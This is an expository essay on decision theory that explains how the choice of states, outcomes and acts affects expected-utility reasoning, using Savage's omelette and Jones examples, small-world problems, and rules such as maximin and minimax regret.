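# The choice of state space in decision theory and its consequences for AI agents' goals

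## How a decision problem is divided into states, outcomes and acts

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. Decision theorists mostly leave it to the agent what to want, and ask whether its choices, beliefs and desires fit together. Their standard rule is expected utility, under which the agent rates how good each possible result of an option would be, weights each rating by the probability of that result, and takes the option with the highest total. The best-known version of the theory, at least among economists, is the one the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954.

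Before anyone can apply the rule, someone has to settle which options there are, what might be true, and which results count as different. Two people may describe the same situation in different ways. Savage had no general method for making these choices. He thought that choosing a manageable description, which he called a "small world", was a matter of judgement and experience.

### An egg that may be rotten

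*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; revised from the 1954 edition) introduces the parts of a decision problem with the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must either use a sixth egg, which may be rotten, or let it go to waste. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unopened.

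| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (5) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (−1) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (4) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (3) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (2) | five-egg omelette (4) |

Each column of the table is a state, which Savage defined as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The cook has no control over which state is true. The set of all states is the state space, S, which has two members here, and any set of states is an event. Each cell holds an outcome. Savage called outcomes "consequences" and let them include anything that may happen to the person, such as money, health or the approval of friends. The set of all outcomes is the outcome space, X, which has six members in this table.

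An act is a row of the table, or formally a function f from S to X that assigns one outcome to each state. For the first row, f(good) = six-egg omelette and f(rotten) = no omelette, five good eggs destroyed. Two acts with the same outcome in every state are therefore the same act. Cracking the egg with the left hand would be a fourth act only if the cook cared which hand was used, in which case the outcomes would differ and the table should show the difference.

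Finally, the agent has preferences among acts. It prefers act f to act g if it would choose f when only those two were available. Savage assumed that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences never form a cycle, such as preferring f to g, g to h, and h to f.

### Expected utility, with numbers

The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for this cook. Those in the first two rows come from *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a set of teaching slides. On that scale an extra dish to wash costs one unit, and the last row continues it on the assumption that wasting a good egg costs two. Write P(s) for the probability that the agent gives to state s, and u(x) for the utility of outcome x. The expected utility of an act is then

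U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states in S. Suppose the cook is 90 per cent sure that the egg is good:

- Break into bowl: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4
- Break into saucer: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9
- Throw away: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2

The cook should break the egg into the bowl. If the probability of a good egg is 80 per cent, the figure on the slides, the bowl and saucer tie at 3.8. Between one third and 80 per cent the saucer is best, and below one third the bin is best. Each of the three acts is therefore right for some cook with these tastes, depending on how likely the cook thinks a good egg is.

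### What Savage proved

Savage argued from preferences alone that an agent should multiply utilities by probabilities and add them up. He laid down axioms, conditions that the preferences of a consistent agent should meet, and derived the formula from them. The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them.

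Savage illustrated the axiom with a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republican or the Democrat were going to win the election, and who concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out that this example shows a simpler rule, that an act which is better in every state is better overall. The axiom itself compares two pairs of acts, and they illustrate it with a race between three horses.

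| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bets f and g pay the same as each other if horse C wins, and so do bets f′ and g′. If C loses, f′ pays the same as f, and g′ pays the same as g. An agent that prefers g to f must therefore prefer g′ to f′, because the bets in each pair can differ only if horse A or B wins.

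From this and the other axioms, Savage derived a representation theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P on the states, and a utility function u on the outcomes, such that the agent prefers one act to another if and only if the first has the higher expected utility. The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

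The theorem derives probability and utility functions from an agent's preferences. It shows that a consistent agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, but not that the agent actually has those probabilities and utilities in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that the derived functions need not match what the agent believes and wants, but treat such a match as the best explanation of preferences that fit the axioms.

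The proof also requires the agent to have preferences over every function from S to X, including those missing from the omelette table. With two states and six outcomes there are 6² = 36 such functions, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and destroys five good eggs if it is good. Another axiom requires that the agent can divide S into events as improbable as it likes, which is impossible with only two states. Savage's theorem therefore applies to the cook only after the states have been divided more finely than the cook's decision requires, usually by adding repeated tosses of an imaginary coin, so that "good" becomes "good and heads" and "good and tails", and so on.

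### Why states should not depend on the act

Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, gives the usual conditions on a set of states: they exclude one another, cover every possibility, and are such that the agent's actions do not affect which one occurs, a condition that is easy to break by accident.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking and wonders whether to quit. "Long life" and "short life" seem natural choices for the columns. Suppose a long life is worth 10 with smoking and 9 without, and a short life is worth 5 with smoking and 4 without. Smoking is better by one unit in each column, so it must come out ahead if both rows use the same probabilities. But smoking changes the probabilities. If the chance of a long life is 0.8 for those who quit and 0.5 for those who do not, quitting is worth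 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 and smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Using one set of probabilities therefore leads to the wrong act, and the sure-thing principle fails in such tables for the same reason.

Savage's solution is to choose different states for the table's columns. The states could describe how the smoker's body would react to tobacco, which quitting does not change, and length of life would then be part of the outcomes. According to the encyclopedia, this approach is circular, because Savage wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but drawing up a suitable table requires already knowing which states the agent believes to be independent of its acts. *States and Eventualities* adds that theorists tacitly assume the states to be independent of the process by which they observe the agent's preferences.

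The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the condition. In his theory, each act has its own probabilities, conditional on the agent's performing it, as in the second calculation above, so the smoker can keep the natural columns. However, the agent's preferences no longer determine a unique probability function.

### Three ways to change the table

If someone redraws the cook's table, the new table may differ from the old one only in wording, it may divide the same contents more or less finely, or it may include something the old one left out.

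Redescription means describing the same option or outcome in other words or by other features. For example, "the egg is rotten" can become "the egg has gone off", and a five-egg omelette can become an omelette one egg short. If only the description changes, S, X, the functions between them and the calculations all stay the same. Savage's agent has preferences over functions, which don't include wording. It is disputed whether a rational agent must also be indifferent to wording, a requirement called description invariance. But some redescriptions also draw a distinction. "Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed" mentions a feature that "five-egg omelette" leaves out, so replacing the shorter phrase with the longer one in only one column separates outcomes that were treated as the same.

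Refinement splits the states already on the list into more specific ones, and coarsening merges them. Savage gives the example of a carton of a dozen eggs, only one of them brown. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state for someone concerned only with that egg, but for someone concerned with the whole dozen it is a set of 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. The smaller world, which describes only the brown egg, ignores the differences between these states but still covers all of them.

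Dividing a state more finely can change an act's total only if the act's outcomes differ between the new states. Splitting the rotten column by shell colour, with the same outcomes in both halves, turns a probability of 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.1 and leaves every total unchanged. Savage also considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. There are then four states, since the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelette. Suppose the cook is 80 per cent sure that the egg is good, the probability at which bowl and saucer tied in the old table, and thinks there is an even chance that a rotten egg would do no harm. If the resulting omelette is worth 3, the bowl now scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = 4.2, against 3.8 for the saucer. The bowl's score rises because the new table includes an outcome that the old one had wrongly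 recorded as "no omelette".

Outcomes can be finer or coarser too. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, merges the two outcomes in the bottom row of the omelette table, because a cook who throws the egg away unopened never learns whether it was good. If the two outcomes are kept separate, and the probability that the egg is good is still 80 per cent, throwing it away has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. If they are merged, the act yields a plain five-egg omelette for certain, which has a utility of 4, and is better than both alternatives. Merging them would have changed nothing if the cook had valued the merged outcome at 2.4, the probability-weighted average of its two parts. The effect of a coarsening therefore depends on the utility the agent gives to the coarser outcome, which the coarser table does not determine.

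The cook may also encounter a possibility that nobody had listed, such as finding that the sixth egg is hard-boiled. The table has no column for this state and no cell for its outcome. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes refinement, in which the space Ω stays the same and the agent can describe more events within it, from expansion, in which Ω grows to Ω ∪ Ω′.

Karni makes the same contrast by building states out of acts and outcomes, so that each state lists the outcome every act would lead to. Two acts that can each have either of two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third act with the same two possible outcomes, each old state splits in two, which is a refinement and gives 2³ = 8 states. If it discovers a third outcome instead, there are 3² = 9 states, five of which include the new outcome and were not part of any old state. Karni calls this a genuine expansion.

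The arithmetic makes the distinction between refining existing states and adding new ones look firmer than it is. If "rotten" only ever meant "no use for an omelette", that column already included the hard-boiled egg, and discovering it refines the table. An agent can also prepare for surprises in advance. The economist Mark Machina, quoted in *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), remarked that someone who expects the unexpected can at best add a last state labelled "none of the above", with "a very ill-defined consequence". Every later surprise then falls within a listed state, but the agent has to assign a utility to an outcome it cannot describe.

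The following chapters cover which of these changes should be allowed to alter an agent's choice, and what happens to the agent's goal when they occur. In Savage's framework a goal is the utility function u, which assigns values only to the outcomes in X, so the cook with the hard-boiled egg has no utility yet for the new outcome.

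## Savage's small worlds inside a grand world

The omelette table leaves out nearly everything else in the cook's life, and it gives a six-egg omelette the same value no matter who comes to breakfast. Every decision table simplifies in this way. Savage called a simplified problem a small world and the full problem, with nothing relevant left out, the grand world. He asked when an agent would make the same choice in both. He found the exact condition for this, but no practical way to check whether it holds.

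### Two proverbs

Savage introduced the problem with two proverbs. "Look before you leap", taken to its extreme, means considering every possible policy for the rest of your life, in the smallest detail and under every possible state of the world, and choosing one now. That policy already specifies what to do in each eventuality, so there is nothing left to decide later. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means dealing with each problem as it comes up.

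*サヴェジ基礎論における術語worldについて(1)* (園, 1993), the first instalment of a Japanese commentary by Shintaro Sono, includes the passage with notes. Savage called the first proverb "preposterous if carried to extremes" and the lifelong plan "utterly ridiculous", because the task is far beyond human ability. Nobody can even plan a picnic or play a game of chess in that way. He set aside another possible reason, that people could come to regret their plan.

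Savage nevertheless kept "look before you leap" as the principle of his theory. In his account, crossing a bridge when one comes to it means confining attention to a world small enough to survey completely and applying the principle there. Using a larger world does no harm in principle. Savage considered using the largest one, the entire past, present and future of the universe, for every decision, but objected that it is too vague and that making it precise would probably stop it from covering everything.

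The economist Ken Binmore reads the passage differently. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) says Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. But Savage was writing about the impossible task of surveying everything, and elsewhere he treated the grand world as the theory's proper subject. In his section on small worlds, which 園 (2000) quotes in full in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*, Savage says the whole book has been guided by the extreme idealisation that a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live. The theory is still somewhat realistic because certain everyday decisions work like that single decision in miniature. 園 (2020), in *サヴェジ基礎論及び用心*, goes further and holds that the preferences Savage cared about were always preferences over the grand world.

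### Outcomes that are really acts

Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Each of these outcomes is itself uncertain, although Jones seems to be choosing between three sure things. The convertible's advantages outweigh its fragility only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm, scenic region. Illness in the family would make buying either car a mistake, and high inflation would make keeping the cash a mistake. Savage concluded that a small-world outcome is a grand-world act, a function that assigns different final outcomes to different grand-world states.

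A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Suppose Jones may receive a convertible, some cash or nothing, and only the weather affects what these are worth to him. He thinks a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely.

| Small-world outcome | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Cash | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To build a small world, Savage sorted the grand-world states into sets that do not overlap. Each set is one small-world state, so "dry" contains every grand-world state with a dry summer. He then picked some grand-world acts to serve as small-world outcomes, which are the rows of the table. A small-world act, such as "car if dry, cash if wet", assigns one of these outcomes to each small-world state.

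Each small-world act corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. Each grand-world state belongs to a small-world state, which determines the prize the ticket gives. The ticket then yields whatever that prize is worth in that grand-world state. The ticket "car if dry, cash if wet" yields 10 in a dry summer and 4 in a wet one, or 7 on average. By Savage's definition, Jones prefers one small-world act to another if he prefers the corresponding grand-world act. He should therefore prefer the ticket to the car for certain, which is worth 6.

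Someone who worked only in the small world would reach the opposite answer. There "car" is a single outcome, and the obvious value to give it is its average, 6. Getting the car for certain then scores 6, and the ticket scores ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5. The probabilities and the average are correct, but the calculation goes wrong because the ticket delivers the car in exactly the summers when it is worth most, and a single value for the car cannot reflect this.

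Savage admitted that even his own account is a simplification. A prize is often an opportunity to choose among several acts, since $1,000, for example, can be spent in many ways. He represented the whole set of acts by the best one.

### The probabilities that small-world choices reveal

Savage's theory infers an agent's beliefs from its bets. Take a better prize a and a worse prize a′, and let the bet on an event B pay a if B happens and a′ if it does not. If the agent would rather bet on B than on another event C, with the same two prizes, then it considers B more probable than C. In a small world, however, the prizes are themselves grand-world acts. The bet on B is really worth

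Σ (s in B) P(s) · u(a(s)) + Σ (s not in B) P(s) · u(a′(s)).

Adding and subtracting the value of a′ in the states of B turns this into

U(a′) + Σ (s in B) P(s) · [u(a(s)) − u(a′(s))].

The first term, the expected utility of a′, is the same for every bet with these prizes, so the agent ranks the bets by the second term. Dividing that term by its value for all the states together gives a number that equals 1 for an event that is certain:

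Q(B) = Σ (s in B) P(s) · [u(a(s)) − u(a′(s))] ÷ Σ (all s) P(s) · [u(a(s)) − u(a′(s))].

Q is the probability that an observer would read off the agent's small-world choices. It weights each state by how much the choice of prize matters there, as well as by how probable the state is. For Jones, different pairs of prizes give different answers:

- Car against nothing: Q(dry) = (½ × 10) ÷ (½ × 10 + ½ × 2) = 5/6
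- Cash against nothing: Q(dry) = (½ × 4) ÷ (½ × 4 + ½ × 4) = 1/2
- Car against cash: Q(dry) = (½ × 6) ÷ (½ × 6 + ½ × (−2)) = 3/2

Jones thinks dry and wet summers are equally likely, but his bets seem to imply three different beliefs, the last of which is not a probability.

Savage's axioms exclude such cases. Under one axiom, the ranking of events must not depend on the prizes, but Jones prefers betting on a dry summer when the prize is the car and is indifferent when it is cash. Under another, an outcome that is better than a second must stay better whichever event occurs, but Jones's preference for the car over the cash reverses in a wet summer. When a small world satisfies all seven axioms, only one probability function can fit the agent's ranking of events, so every pair of prizes that differ in overall value must give the same Q.

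Three of the seven axioms carry over from the grand world to any small world with finitely many outcomes. The other four can fail, as two of them do for Jones. Savage called a small world that satisfies all seven a pseudo-microcosm. It is a true microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the grand world.

Jones's problem becomes a pseudo-microcosm if we remove the cash, leaving only the car and nothing as prizes, and add enough coin tosses to make the states as fine as the axioms require. With only one pair of prizes, there is only one answer for the probability of dry weather, Q(dry) = 5/6. Using this probability and a utility of 6 for the car, "car if dry, nothing if wet" scores 5/6 × 6 = 5, which equals its value in the grand world. Savage proved that in any pseudo-microcosm, the average grand-world values work as utilities provided that the agent combines them with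 Q, a result he found "somewhat surprising". But Q may differ from the agent's beliefs. If Jones reads a weather forecast and uses ½ instead, a bet on dry and a bet on wet both score 3, although in the grand world the bet on dry is worth 5 and the bet on wet is worth 1.

Q(B) equals P(B) only if the average advantage of a over a′ is the same within B as it is overall. In a microcosm, this must hold for every small-world event with positive probability. Cash meets this condition because its advantage over receiving nothing is 4 in every state. The car does not, because its advantage over receiving nothing is 6 on average but 10 in a dry summer.

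The same failure can occur with infinitely many small-world states. In Savage's own example, the grand-world states are the points of a square, and the probability of a region is its area. The small-world states are the vertical lines, and the prizes are nothing and various multiples of one positive function h. Any pair of different prizes used to infer the agent's probabilities from its choices yields the same Q, which weights each line by the average of h along it. Unless these averages are all equal, Q differs from P, but the agent's choices show no inconsistency that would reveal the difference.

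### Savage's hope and Joyce's condition

Savage felt that the chance of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm that is not a microcosm was "remote", but he offered no proof. He called the lack of a usable test "to say the least, ground for caution". Without such a test, even someone who follows the axioms faithfully in a small world cannot rule out having mistaken the wrong probabilities for the right ones.

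If a small world satisfies the axioms and contains two unequal outcomes that each have the same value in every grand-world state, then Q = P. But to know that an outcome's value never changes, an agent would have to survey the grand world, and the small world was supposed to make that unnecessary. Savage wrote that a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had forced this point into his "reluctant mind".

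The other situation is a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the prize, so the events are independent of what the prizes are worth. If a coin decided whether Jones got the car, a dry summer would be equally likely after heads or tails. The car would be worth 6 either way, and Q(heads) would be ½. Savage's confidence is reasonable for cases like this, but less so for the weather, illness and inflation in his own example, since each changes what the prizes are worth.

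The philosopher James Joyce proposed that an agent may rely on a small-world decision if it is committed to thinking that it would choose the same act in the grand world. The agent has to estimate the grand-world answer but does not have to do the grand-world calculation. If Jones knows that convertibles are no fun in the rain but still uses a single value for the car, he fails the condition and should redraw the table. If he has never thought about rain, he can meet the condition and still choose the worse act. The condition therefore establishes only that a choice is reasonable given what the agent believes, and Savage wanted more than that from a microcosm.

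Joyce also used small worlds to criticise the causal decision theory of the philosopher David Lewis. *Interventionist decision theory* (Stern, 2017) reports Joyce's argument that Lewis's theory fails because it does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. The theory evaluates acts by "dependency hypotheses", which state how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Stern fits these hypotheses to simplified problems by expressing them in the language of causal models, which describe what would happen if someone intervened to change one variable.

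An agent can also allow for what its small world may have left out. In Savage's framework, a constant act, which yields the same outcome in every state, is as good as that outcome. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, drops this assumption, because an agent that suspects gaps in its list of states should not trust an act merely because it looks constant. Under Modica's axioms, the agent moves the value of each constant act towards that of a neutral outcome, multiplying the difference by a factor that expresses its trust in the model. If the neutral outcome is worth 4 and the factor is 0.8, an act that seems to guarantee an outcome worth 10 is worth 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8. Acts that seem to guarantee outcomes worse than the neutral one move up in the same way. This adjustment makes the agent less sure of everything on its list, but doesn't help it identify what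 is missing.

In *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, Drechsler (2012) uses "option uncertainty" for cases in which the agent cannot assign a unique outcome to an act in each state. Drechsler assumes that people dislike this uncertainty and that the status quo is free of it, and derives the well-known tendency to stick with the status quo. For Jones, that would mean keeping the $1,000.

### Restricting the theory, or treating it as an analogy

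Binmore would use the theory only where an agent can work through the possible outcomes before it acts. Savage's axioms require choices to be consistent with one another, but they don't require the beliefs behind them to be accurate. Binmore thinks the axioms get their authority from a process that the formal theory leaves out, in which the agent makes snap judgements, checks them against one another, and revises them until they no longer conflict. Savage did this himself when the French economist Maurice Allais showed him that Savage's answers to a set of choices violated his own axioms.

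The process works only if the agent can consider in advance every piece of information it might later receive. Binmore compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who measure a triangle in a flat field, find that its angles add up to 180 degrees, and assume the same holds for a triangle drawn across the whole Earth. Games are small worlds almost by definition, since their rules list everything that can happen, but scientific research is not a small world because nobody can guess which states future scientists will think worth distinguishing.

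Other writers distinguish small worlds from large ones in similar ways. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world large if the agent cannot plan for some situations in it before they arise. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer working out which soup can uses the least tin with one designing a flight control system, whose operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for the same methods. A large world in this sense is a situation that nobody can describe completely, whereas Savage's grand world is a complete description that he imagined for the sake of argument.

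Binmore is right that consistency is worth little if the agent has not thought the problem through, but an agent can easily survey a small world and still be misled by it. When Jones can win the car, the cash or nothing, checking his bets against one another would expose the conflict between 5/6 and 1/2. When the cash is removed, his bets are consistent, and checking them would not show that 5/6 is not his real opinion about the summer. Binmore also reverses the order of Savage's construction. Savage assumes that the axioms hold in the grand world and allows that some of them may fail in small ones.

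The statistician Glenn Shafer gave a more radical answer. Experiments had shown that people often violate the axioms, but most theorists thought this irrelevant to whether people ought to obey them. Shafer (1986) replied in *Savage Revisited* that Savage's case for the axioms rests heavily on assumptions that those experiments refuted. In Shafer's view, people construct their probabilities and preferences rather than having them ready-made for a table to record, and they also construct the small worlds in which they make these judgements. An expected utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, comparing the decision at hand to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and sometimes another argument is better.

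Shafer's view fits Jones's problem well. In a game of chance, the prizes are worth the same whatever number comes up, which is the condition Savage needed for a microcosm. The analogy with gambling is therefore good for the coin but poor for the weather, at least as long as "car" is a single outcome. Shafer's view also makes the theory weaker than Savage had hoped. The theory can no longer show on its own that someone is irrational, because a person who rejects its advice may simply have found the comparison with gambling unconvincing.

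### Outcomes that cannot occur in every state

Jones's table can be fixed by treating "car in a dry summer" and "car in a wet summer" as separate outcomes, worth 10 and 2. Each outcome then has a fixed value, and the small-world totals are correct, at 6 and 7. But this change conflicts with Savage's requirement that the agent have preferences over every function from states to outcomes. These functions include constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, and one of them would have to give Jones a car in a dry summer even when the summer is wet.

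Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that the omelette example has the same problem, because one constant act would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even when one egg is rotten. Savage's discussion of constant acts does not solve it. He imagined a person choosing between a tennis racquet and a bathing suit before a picnic that may be near a tennis court or near water. Since a racquet is worth little on a beach, he said the outcomes should be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the sand with a new racquet while the friends swim. The theory then requires a constant act that provides the swim even where there is no water.

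Agents can imagine impossible things, but Savage's theory asks them to rank these alongside their real options. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) criticize theories like Savage's for representing events that the agent considers impossible. Replacing each outcome with a sum of money that the agent finds equally good would avoid the problem, since the agent could receive money in any state. Gaifman and Liu reply that this gives up the theory's main attraction, its ability to evaluate outcomes other than money and goods.

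*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) proposes a repair that needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, as part of a simplified version of Savage's system. Suppose the better act always wins a certain prize and the worse one never does. The agent's preferences among bets for this prize give its probabilities, as in Savage's original proof, which needs no other constant acts at that stage. If an act f is no better than winning and no worse than not winning, its utility is the probability of an event E such that the agent is indifferent between f and a bet that wins the prize if E occurs. Such an event always exists, because the axioms allow the agent to divide events as finely as it likes, and so to close in on f with bets from above and below.

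The utilities of single outcomes can then be calculated. Suppose the cook is 80 per cent sure that the egg is good, and considers an act that yields a six-egg omelette if it is good and no prize if it is rotten. If this act is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the prize, the omelette has a utility of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The cook never has to imagine making the omelette with a rotten egg. The method covers acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and assigns utilities only to outcomes that some act can bring about with nonzero probability. Gaifman and Liu consider this enough for any decision that people actually face, and it is hard to think of a counterexample.

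The two constant outcomes do a great deal of work, however. They must be available in every state, and they must also be worth the same in every state, which is the very thing Savage could not check without looking at the grand world. If Jones took "car" and "nothing" as his two constant outcomes, the method would return a probability of 5/6 for a dry summer. Nothing in his choices would contradict it, as two descriptions of Jones show:

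| Description of Jones | P(dry) | Utility of car (dry, wet) | Utility of cash (dry, wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the weather even | 1/2 | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Expects a dry summer | 5/6 | 6, 6 | 2.4, 12 |

Multiplying each utility by the probability of its state gives the same products in both rows: 5 and 1 for the car, 2 and 2 for the cash. Every ticket Jones could hold therefore has the same total under both descriptions, so an observer cannot distinguish them by watching which tickets Jones chooses. Economists call a utility state-dependent if it varies with the state in this way. Savage's theorem singles out one probability function because it assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Gaifman and Liu need that assumption for only two outcomes. If an observer drops it altogether, the choices no longer determine what Jones believes about the weather.

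### Building the states from acts or from language

Some theorists, including Karni, do not start from a fixed list of states. Karni's states list what each act would lead to. In the omelette problem, breaking the egg into the bowl has two possible outcomes, and so does breaking it into the saucer. Throwing it away has one, since Karni merges the two outcomes that Savage's table lists for that act. This gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states, twice as many as Savage had. In one of the extra states, an egg that passes inspection in the saucer would have ruined the omelette if broken into the bowl. In the other, an egg that fails inspection would have been fine in the bowl. Savage excluded these states by assuming that inspection is infallible, whereas Karni lets the cook decide whether they are possible.

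Karni insists that states should be observable, so that different people could agree on which one obtains. But nobody can observe a whole state in his sense, because a patient who has surgery at one hospital never learns how the same operation would have gone at another. The patient learns only that the true state is one of those in which the operation at the first hospital had the result it did.

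In Karni's framework, an agent may build one grand list from all the acts and outcomes it can think of, or a new small list for each decision. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with “Small Worlds”* develops a version of the second approach, in which the agent creates a small world for each situation from the events that seem relevant to the act it is considering. Karni regards the two approaches as essentially the same apart from what goes into the list, though he notes that only the first requires beliefs to be consistent across decisions. That difference seems larger than he allows, because Jones's bets on the car and on the cash are inconsistent with each other.

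In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) do not assume a list of states or, in their general version, a list of outcomes. They start from the language in which the agent describes its options. This language contains yes-or-no tests, such as "the summer is dry", and basic choices, such as "take the car". The agent can combine tests with "and" and "not", and can combine choices into larger ones written as short programs, such as "if the summer is dry, take the car; otherwise, take the cash".

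The agent's preferences are over these programs. If they satisfy certain axioms, a theorem like Savage's supplies the states and outcomes as well as the probabilities and utilities. A test becomes the set of states in which it is true, and a program becomes an act in Savage's sense. When the agent cannot compare some pairs of programs, the theorem yields a set of probability or utility functions instead of a single one.

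The theory also includes what the agent takes for granted. If a person recognizes that "90 out of 100 patients survive" and "10 out of 100 patients die" are the same fact, Blume and colleagues add the equivalence as an axiom about the world, and the two tests are true in the same states. Without that axiom, the constructed state space can include states in which one sentence is true and the other false. A person who doesn't notice the equivalence can therefore prefer different treatments under the two descriptions without violating the axioms on preferences.

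This is closer than Savage's approach to how people face decisions, since they seldom start with a table of states and outcomes. It also makes the conditions of the result easier to satisfy. Since the outcomes are part of the construction, the theorist can always separate "car in a dry summer" from "car in a wet summer", and so can accommodate Jones's preference for the ticket over the car. But the two descriptions of Jones in the table above then fit his programs equally well, although one gives even odds on the weather and the other gives odds of five to one. A state space constructed in this way shows that the agent's choices make sense on some view of the world, but not necessarily on the agent's own view.

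## Which decision rules depend on how the possibilities are divided

A list of states can include everything that matters and still mislead an agent if its decision rule depends on how many states are listed. Suppose an agent can have 4 units of utility for certain, or a bet that yields 10 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not, and has no idea how likely rain is. Under the principle of indifference, the agent treats the listed states as equally likely. With the states "rain" and "no rain", the bet has an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5, so the agent takes the bet. Splitting "no rain" into "cloudy but dry" and "sunny" changes neither the weather nor the bet, but each of the three states now gets a probability of one third, so the bet's expected utility falls to about 3.33 and the agent takes the sure 4.

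*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) calls this way of choosing the Laplace rule, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The most influential objection is that the division into states seems arbitrary, which makes the choice arbitrary too. The problem comes from counting states, not from averaging over them. An agent that thinks rain has a probability of ½ would split the other half between "cloudy but dry" and "sunny", and the bet would still score 5. Any argument that counts cases has the same problem, including arguments about how many of an agent's possible goals would lead to a given behaviour.

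### Rules that ignore duplicate states

An agent can also choose without probabilities. Maximin ranks each act by its worst outcome. Minimax regret compares each act with the best act in the same state and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. *The Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Sinn, 1980) credits maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Niehans and Savage.

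| Act | Rain | No rain | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Maximin recommends the sure 4, and minimax regret recommends the bet. Splitting "no rain" in two repeats a column of the table, which changes neither the smallest nor the largest number in a row. Both rules therefore satisfy a condition that the mathematician John Milnor called column duplication in *Games Against Nature* (1951): adding a copy of an existing column should not change the recommendation (TU Delft lecture slides, 2010).

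Both rules can change their recommendation when a new column is not a copy of an existing one. Suppose the agent realises that the sure 4 will arrive as a cheque, which might bounce and leave it with a bank charge, for a utility of −1. If that happens on a dry day, the bet yields 0, so it now has the better worst case and maximin switches to it. Or suppose the bookmaker might disappear with the agent's deposit on a rainy day, so that the bet yields −3 while the sure option still yields 4. The bet's largest regret rises to 7, and minimax regret switches to the sure 4. "Rain" and "no rain" already covered these cases, but the old table gave them the wrong outcomes. Each new state changes the recommendation however improbable it is, because neither rule takes probability into account.

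Binmore considers column duplication indispensable for choices without probabilities. Gustafsson uses three acts and a state split in two to prove that column duplication conflicts with other conditions that seem equally reasonable.

| Act | First state | Second state, one half | Second state, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, a yields 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and b yields the reverse. An agent with no reason to think either state more probable should be indifferent between a and b. If splitting a state makes no difference, the agent should still be indifferent afterwards, and adding c to the table should not affect how it compares a with b. Act c is b with the first and last columns swapped, so the agent should also be indifferent between b and c. It should therefore be indifferent between a and c. But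 c is never worse than a, and it is better in the middle column.

Maximin and minimax regret avoid the contradiction by accepting that a and c are equally good, since their worst outcomes and largest regrets are the same. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains why rules of this kind ignore so much, using a simplified version of a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Suppose an agent does not care which states the utilities fall in, ignores duplicates, and respects a weak form of dominance, the principle that an act which is better in every state is better overall. Such an agent must be indifferent between any two acts with the same best and worst outcomes, whatever their other outcomes are.

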